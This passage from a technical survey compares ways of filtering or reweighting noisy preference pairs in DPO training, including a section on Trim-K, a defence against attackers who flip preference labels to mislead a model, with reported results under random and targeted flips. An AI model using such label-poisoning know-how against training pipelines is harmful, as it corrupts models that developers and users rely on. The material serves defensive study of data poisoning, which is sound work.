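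The rules use only the recorded order and quantities computed from the model. These inputs can be the same when the model is wrong about a correctly labelled pair and when it is right about a mislabelled one, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Separating them requires information from outside the model, such as another vote, a checked answer or the annotator's record on other pairs.

The agreement rule compares each pair with other labels, so it uses some information from outside the pair. But those labels can share a bias. For example, if most pairs in a batch reward confident answers, the gradient of a pair that prefers a cautious correction may oppose the batch's average gradient.

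Filtering out similar pairs can also discard useful information. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may be identical except for one wrong sign and the final answer. Their hidden embeddings will be similar on average, so the pair will probably have a high CHES score, even though it shows exactly which step was wrong. Dropping it may still be sensible under DPO, because training on it might make the correct solution less likely. In that case, the problem is how DPO uses the pair, and a model might learn from it safely with another loss.

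The share of a rule's exclusions that are mistaken depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose a model contradicts 90% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones, and a rule drops every contradicted pair. Out of 1,000 pairs with 5% of labels wrong, the rule would drop 45 mislabelled pairs and 190 correct ones, so 19% of its exclusions would be justified. With 40% of labels wrong, it would drop 360 mislabelled pairs and 120 correct ones, and 75% would be justified. A rule that performs well on heavily corrupted data may therefore remove mostly correctly labelled pairs from a carefully labelled dataset.

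Some hard pairs seem to harm training even when their labels are right. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues found that models learn preference pairs in a consistent order across training runs, and they argue that the most difficult examples hinder alignment because they exceed the model's capacity. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) supports this. The researchers ranked prompts by the average reward of the model's own responses and found that running DPO on the lowest quarter gave worse results than running it on the same number of other prompts. Difficulty carried over only partly to other models, so a pair that is too hard for one model may be useful to a stronger one.

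Whether a rule removes a pair can also depend on how difficulty is measured. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues compared explicit margins, which come from a separate reward model or judge, with the implicit margins in the model being trained. The two often gave contradictory assessments of the same data. The model may still have something to learn from a pair with a large explicit margin and a small implicit one, but a rule that used only the implicit margin might discard it. They therefore combined both margins in one score.

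## What is lost when pairs are left out

Excluding a pair removes both its noise and its information. The average gradient over the remaining pairs is less noisy, but it is biased if the excluded pairs would have moved the model in a different direction. A small calculation shows when the reduction in noise outweighs the bias.

### Bias against variance

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and training should follow the average of their true gradients. The model has one parameter, so each gradient is a single number. The gradient computed in training for each pair is the true one plus independent noise, with variance 1 for 800 of the pairs and 25 for the other 200.

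Averaging over all 1,000 pairs gives an unbiased estimate with an expected squared error of

$$\frac{800\times 1 + 200\times 25}{1000^2} = 0.0058.$$

The 200 noisy pairs cause 86% of this error. Averaging over the other 800 alone cuts the noise to 1/800, or 0.00125. But if the average true gradients of the two groups differ by $\Delta$, this estimate misses the target by $0.2\Delta$, and its expected squared error is

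$$0.00125 + 0.04\,\Delta^2.$$

Exclusion therefore reduces the error only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.34. It can increase the error by much more than it can reduce it. At $\Delta = 0$, exclusion cuts the error by 78%, but at $\Delta = 1$ it makes the error seven times as large.

With 100 pairs in the same proportions, the noise terms are ten times as large and the bias is unchanged, so exclusion is worthwhile up to a $\Delta$ of 1.07. With 60,000 pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback, the limit is 0.04. Exclusion is therefore easier to justify for small datasets than for large ones. Dropping the noisiest pairs from a batch of 64 may well improve that one step, but over thousands of steps the noise partly cancels while the bias adds up.

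Down-weighting the noisy pairs works better than keeping them at full weight or excluding them. At the break-even point, keeping and excluding both give an error of 0.0058, while giving each noisy pair a weight of 0.44 lowers it to 0.0034. The best weight rises from 0.04 when $\Delta$ is zero towards 1 as $\Delta$ grows, so complete exclusion is never the best option in this example. However, nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance, and an estimate from the data would have a standard error of about 0.36, which is larger than the break-even value.

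The example also assumes that the noisy gradients are right on average, and wrong labels break this assumption. At the start of DPO, reversing a label exactly reverses the pair's gradient. If 40% of the labels in the noisy group were wrong, that group's average gradient would shrink to a fifth of its true value, so keeping the pairs would also cause bias.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

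*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers a dataset in which someone has reversed up to $K$ labels to mislead the model. The people training the model know the limit $K$ but not which labels are wrong, and they have no clean data for comparison. The proposed defence, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs that would do the most damage if their labels were wrong, without trying to find the labels that actually are.

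The theory covers log-linear models, which represent each response by a fixed feature vector $\psi(x,y)$ and learn only the feature weights. The two responses' features differ by $v = \psi(x,y^+) - \psi(x,y^-)$. The DPO gradient of a correctly labelled pair is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\rho)\,v$, and reversing the label changes it to $+\beta\,\sigma(\rho)\,v$. Because $\sigma(\rho)$ and $\sigma(-\rho)$ sum to 1, the reversal shifts the gradient by exactly $\beta v$, whatever the model's current weights.

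The length of this shift, $s = \beta\|v\|$, is the pair's impact score. Trim-K computes it once before training. The score doesn't depend on which response is labeled as preferred, so an attacker can't hide a pair by swapping its labels.

Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives each pair at rank $r \le K$ a weight of $\exp(-(K+1-r)/\tau)$. The main experiment used $K = 48{,}000$ and $\tau = 20{,}000$, which gives the highest-ranked pair a weight of 0.09 and the pair at rank $K$ a weight of almost 1. The average weight over the 48,000 pairs is 0.38.

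Trim-K removes pairs whose responses have very different features, whereas similarity filters such as CHES remove pairs whose responses are alike, because the two rules guard against different problems. In a log-linear model, a pair has a large effect when its responses' features are very different and almost none when they are nearly identical, whether or not its label is correct. Trim-K therefore gives up the pairs from which the model would learn fastest if the labels were correct. Applying both kinds of filter to one dataset would leave only pairs whose responses differ moderately.

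Yang and colleagues split the resulting error in the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla\tilde F_G - \nabla F = \underbrace{(\nabla F_G - \nabla F)}_{\text{defence bias}} + \underbrace{(\nabla\tilde F_G - \nabla F_G)}_{\text{surviving damage}}.$$

Here $F$ is the DPO loss on the full dataset with correct labels, $F_G$ is the loss on the kept pairs with correct labels, and $\tilde F_G$ is the loss on the kept pairs with the recorded labels. The defence bias comes from removing pairs and arises even when every label is right. The surviving damage comes from reversed labels that the rule missed.

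The main theorem bounds the length of the total error. With $N$ pairs, removed scores $s_{(1)},\dots,s_{(K)}$ and a highest kept score of $\delta$, the error is at most

$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K},$$

whichever labels the attacker reversed. The first fraction bounds the defence bias. The second bounds the surviving damage, and allows for the worst case in which all $K$ reversed labels are among the kept pairs.

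Suppose $N$ is 1,000, $K$ is 200, the removed scores average 1.2 and $\delta$ is 0.8. The defence bias is then at most 0.40 and the surviving damage at most 0.20, for a total of 0.60. Without trimming, the same argument bounds the damage from 200 reversed labels by $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, or 0.24. The bound with trimming can never be smaller than the bound without it, because its first fraction already contains that sum. The true defence bias may be far below its limit, and it is zero if the removed pairs have the same average gradient as the rest. But the bound alone gives no reason to trim, and Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods.

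Under further assumptions, including that training stays within a bounded region, the model's parameters drift from the clean result by at most the gradient error divided by the curvature of the loss. Adding a penalty that pulls the parameters towards their starting values increases the curvature but also adds bias.

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 384 features from a small, frozen embedding model. In three conditions, the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's probabilities over 100 candidate responses and those of a model trained by DPO on all the clean data. A divergence of zero means the two models assign identical probabilities, but the measure does not show whether the responses are good.

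| Method | Clean labels, $K=0$ | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K works very well when it removes exactly the pairs whose labels were reversed. Against targeted flips, which aim to push the model towards a particular result, it did worse than plain DPO. Only 42% of those flips were among the removed pairs, so trimming lowered the share of wrong labels from 30% to 25% and discarded almost 28,000 correctly labelled pairs. Most of the improvement in that column comes from the penalty.

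Assuming too many flips makes the result measurably worse. When the labels were all correct but the researchers set $K$ to 48,000, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. Trim-K had the same divergence in the test with flips on the highest-impact pairs, because it keeps identical data in both cases. Losing high-impact pairs seems to be especially harmful. With clean labels and the penalty in place, removing the highest-impact pairs left the model 0.009 further from the clean result than removing the same number at random.

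In another test, the researchers fixed the true share of targeted flips at 20% and varied the assumed share from 0% to 32%. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the divergence for Trim-K without the penalty rose from 0.082 to 0.110. These values are on a different scale from those in the table above. The researchers then chose the best $K$ for each run by comparing the results with a clean model, which a real defender wouldn't have. In eight of nine runs without the penalty, the best choice was not to trim. Yet the guarantee holds only if $K$ is at least the true number of flips, so a careful user would choose a high value.

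None of these experiments trained a full language model. The pattern was similar in a small nonlinear model, where the impact scores change during training. Trim-K alone did worse than DPO against targeted flips, but Trim-K with the penalty did better than the penalty alone.

### What ComPO recovers from low-margin pairs

ComPO's standard recipe removes low-margin pairs from DPO training and then trains on some of them with another method. Chen and colleagues therefore trained three versions of each model: one with DPO on all pairs, one with DPO on only the larger-margin pairs, and one with ComPO added after the filtered DPO. The table gives win rates in percent, length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2 and raw for Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge.

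| Model | AlpacaEval 2: all pairs | Filtered | Filtered, then ComPO | Arena-Hard: all pairs | Filtered | Filtered, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 23.1 |

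On these benchmarks, removing the low-margin pairs made almost no difference to DPO. The length-controlled rate fell slightly for both Mistral models and rose slightly for both Llama models, with an average change of −0.02 points.

Adding ComPO, which used only 100 of the removed pairs, raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 to 2.9 points over filtered DPO. However, the two AlpacaEval scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct are the best of five runs. The next table gives both average and best scores for that model, and it uses GPT-4.1 as the Arena-Hard judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, which the table above used.

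| Low-margin pairs | Perturbations per pair | Length-controlled: average | Best | Raw: average | Best | Arena-Hard: average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,600 | 25.02 | 26.17 | 17.50 | 18.32 | 10.80 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 3,300 | 25.91 | 27.14 | 19.21 | 20.25 | 11.02 | 11.2 |
| 300 | 3,300 | 26.28 | 27.59 | 20.07 | 21.35 | 11.76 | 12.1 |

The average gain in the length-controlled rate with 1,600 perturbations is 1.13 points, about half the 2.28-point gain in the main comparison. It is unclear from the paper whether the scores for the other three models also come from best runs. If they do, those models' gains would shrink too.

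Tripling the number of pairs from 100 to 300 raised all three averages. If each average covers five runs, the gain of 0.37 points in the length-controlled rate is smaller than its standard error of about 0.6, but the gain of 0.74 on Arena-Hard is about five times its standard error. This is some evidence that the removed pairs still contain information after the first hundred. On the length-controlled measure, though, the best run with 100 pairs scored higher than the average run with 300.

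Excluding the low-margin pairs from DPO may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues also applied ComPO to a Mistral model that DPO had trained on all the pairs, and it reached a length-controlled rate of 27.03% and a raw rate of 20.85%. The version that started from filtered DPO reached 27.14% and 20.25%. They did not report a comparison with ComPO on 100 larger-margin pairs, so some of the benefit might come from ComPO's kind of update rather than from the low-margin pairs themselves.

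The clear failure is on Arena-Hard, where Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell from 14.2% to 10.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that its raw win rate favours long answers, since the average response length was 468 after ComPO and 513 after DPO on all pairs. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose. The choice of judge seems to matter more, since the loss disappeared with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Filtered DPO then scored 10.5%, and ComPO averaged 10.8% with the same number of perturbations.

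This model's gain on MT-Bench also looks too large. Its score rose from 5.73 to 7.69 out of 10, while the other three models gained about 0.1. A change in the evaluation setup seems a more likely cause than 100 pairs.

ComPO also leaves pairs out through its skip threshold. In the test on ten low-margin pairs, three averaged fewer than the required 320 favourable answers out of 1,600. If that share is typical, and those runs used 1,600 perturbations, about 30 of the 100 pairs never change the model. The ablations in the 2026 paper's main text vary the number of perturbations, the layers, the entry threshold and the number of pairs, but not the skip threshold, so the effect of skipping pairs is unknown.

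Chen and colleagues also developed an online version of ComPO, for pairs collected during training, which widens the gap between pairs that pass the threshold and pairs that fail. It stores the batches that passed during the previous 50 iterations and sometimes trains on them again with fresh perturbations. This replay raised the length-controlled rate by 0.35 to 1.14 points on three models. Skipped batches are not replayed, although their success rates might have improved as the model changed.

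### Corrections that keep every pair

Instead of removing suspect pairs, a method can change the loss to allow for wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), uses the loss

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{recorded label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

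where $L$ is the ordinary DPO loss. Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the DPO loss on the true labels. The cDPO loss, which adds the two terms instead of subtracting one, doesn't have this property.

Subtracting the reversed loss changes each pair's weight in the gradient to $\sigma(-\rho) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this adds one third to the weight of every pair, even if its label is wrong. In a group of similar pairs, correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the added weight has a net effect in the correct direction, which exactly offsets the loss caused by the wrong labels.

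rDPO's correction for wrong labels increases variance. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for log-linear models, that the error is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. To match the bound for clean labels, rDPO needs 2.8 times as many pairs when 20% of labels are wrong, and 6.25 times as many when 30% are. Knowing exactly which 30% were wrong and removing them would reduce the 6.25 to 1.43.

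As with DPO, a large model can fit each label separately, which prevents the averaging from working. The rDPO loss of a single pair also has no lower bound.

The assumption that reversals are random matters a great deal in practice. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, rDPO had a divergence of 0.010 under random reversals, a quarter of plain DPO's and the best of all the methods. Under targeted reversals, its divergence was 1.079, almost four times DPO's.

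Two newer methods give each pair its own probability of being reversed, $\varepsilon_i$. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the recorded preference, the probability of seeing that label is

$$(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p).$$

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced in *When Human Preferences Flip*, minimises the negative logarithm of this expression. Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), the method of Luo and colleagues, uses the same expression with a reliability weight $w_i = 1-\varepsilon_i$. For a given $\varepsilon_i$, both methods therefore multiply $\beta$ in the DPO gradient by

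$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p + \varepsilon_i}\,(1-p).$$

The table compares this weight with those of the simpler methods. A negative weight moves the model against the recorded label.

| Method | $p = 90\%$ | $p = 50\%$ | $p = 10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.23 |
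| FA-DPO or RW-DPO, $\varepsilon_i = 0.2$ | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| FA-DPO or RW-DPO, $\varepsilon_i = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FA-DPO or RW-DPO, $\varepsilon_i = 0.8$ | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.07 |

Excluding a pair has the same effect as setting $\varepsilon_i$ to 0.5, which treats its label as random. This is the right choice only when the label contains no information. A label that is probably wrong is still useful, because the model can learn from the reversed label.

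FA-DPO estimates $\varepsilon_i$ by logistic regression on features of the pair, such as the responses' lengths, likelihoods and DPO rewards. It alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, Mistral-7B ranked 78.5% of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO and 62.1% after DPO. Its win rate against the model before preference training was 59.0% after FA-DPO and 35.4% after DPO.

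These gains probably overstate what the method would achieve on real errors. The researchers simulated the reversals with a logistic model of the same kinds of features, and reversed only pairs that the model gave a probability of at least 0.8. Annotators' mistakes are unlikely to follow such a regular rule. On UltraFeedback's original labels, Xu and colleagues found that FA-DPO raised the accuracy of the small model Pythia-1B from 68.2% to 73.1% but did not improve its win rate, which was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO.

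RW-DPO gives each pair a separate weight, $w_i$, without modelling why labels are wrong. The loss includes a penalty on $-\log w_i$ to keep the method from down-weighting every label that conflicts with the model's ranking. A pair keeps a weight of exactly 1 if the model's ranking matches the label or differs from it by only a small margin. In the language-model experiments, a label loses weight when the margin in its favour is more than 0.85 robust standard deviations below zero. At two standard deviations below zero, the first update reduces its weight to 0.66.

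With some settings RW-DPO can reverse a label by reducing its weight to zero, but with these settings the weights stay above one half, so the method down-weighted pairs without correcting their labels. Its theoretical guarantees cover a linear model with settings that allow reversal, so they don't apply to these runs. Luo and colleagues also prove that recovering every reversed label from one vote per pair requires reward differences of about $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. For their 19,852 pairs this is 9.9, and with that difference a rater would choose the worse response only about once in 20,000 comparisons.

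The table gives the methods' win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, all tested on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Both rDPO and cDPO received the true share of reversed labels.

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
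| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO mixes the losses for the recorded and the reversed label according to the margin. Neither it nor RW-DPO performed worse as the share of wrong labels grew. Finding the wrong labels can't fully explain this. The share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on reversed pairs was 10%, 20% and 30%, as expected by chance. RW-DPO's share was higher, at 26% to 51%, but its win rates were no higher than PLC-DPO's. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. Either the original data contain many errors, or weakening DPO's updates on pairs whose labels the margin contradicts helps for other reasons, perhaps by limiting overconfidence.

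Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), introduced by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, keeps every pair without estimating any error rate. Its loss is $-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}[p^{1/\beta'}]$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives a pair's label and the average is over pairs. With $\beta' = 1$, each pair's DPO gradient is multiplied by a factor proportional to $p$, so a label with a tenth of the probability gets a tenth of the weight. Yang and colleagues point out that this formula is a soft minimum, which favours the pairs with the lowest losses, although the paper describes it as optimising against the worst case. If the model starts to give wrong labels high probability, the correct ones lose influence. This may be why Dr. DPO's divergence under targeted flips was 1.066, nearly as large as rDPO's.

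### Whose preferences count as noise

All of these corrections assume that each pair has one true preference and that a contrary label is a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) tested this assumption on two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which every preference was slight or a tie. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

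The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt, with two valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes. Still, errors were clearly not the main source of disagreement. Most dissenting annotators apparently wanted something else from the model. Even the row for errors includes cases where annotators noticed or weighed mistakes in the responses differently, so it isn't a count of wrong labels.

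Each method loses these preferences differently. Suppose that 70% of people prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, and that each pair has one vote. DPO trained on all the votes would learn, on average, a 70% probability that the short answer is preferred. If rDPO treats the 30% as errors, its correction removes them from the average and moves that probability towards 100%. A filter that drops the labels the model contradicts would have the same effect. Dropping every pair on which several annotators disagree also discards the majority's votes, so the model keeps whatever tendency it had before preference training.

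A rule that minimises the average error is most likely to exclude the groups with the fewest pairs. In the example with 1,000 pairs, excluding the noisy group reduced the average error only if the gap $\Delta$ between the groups was below 0.34. If the noisy group had 50 pairs instead of 200, the limit would double to 0.68, because a smaller group has less effect on the overall average. Excluding it would bias that average by only $0.05\Delta$, but the people in the excluded group would get a model that misses their own preferences by the full $\Delta$.

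The same evidence casts doubt on RE-PO's low reliability estimates for some MultiPref annotators. Errors contributed to only 14% of the disputed MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, so a low estimate could reflect unusual taste. The study doesn't show whether the dissenters belong to particular social groups, though it cites earlier findings that judgements of offensive language vary with people's background and identity.

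Some preference data is lost before anyone chooses a training method. The original release of HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs because it excludes those with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them to reach 12,000. Combining votes into a single label also hides disagreement. A reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels predicted almost as large an average gap between two responses when annotators strongly disagreed (1.34 points) as when they agreed (1.57 points).

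Keeping the individual votes preserves more information. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on all the annotations to predict a range of opinions for each response instead of a single score. These models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting the range of opinions doesn't by itself serve the minority, since a model that has learned a 70–30 split still needs a way to identify which kind of answer a particular user wants.

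Standard benchmarks would probably not detect what is lost when pairs are excluded. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, and mark models down for asking a user to clarify an ambiguous request. Most of the evidence that exclusion does no harm comes from such judges or from accuracy on majority labels. A filter that removed every minority preference could leave those scores unchanged or raise them.
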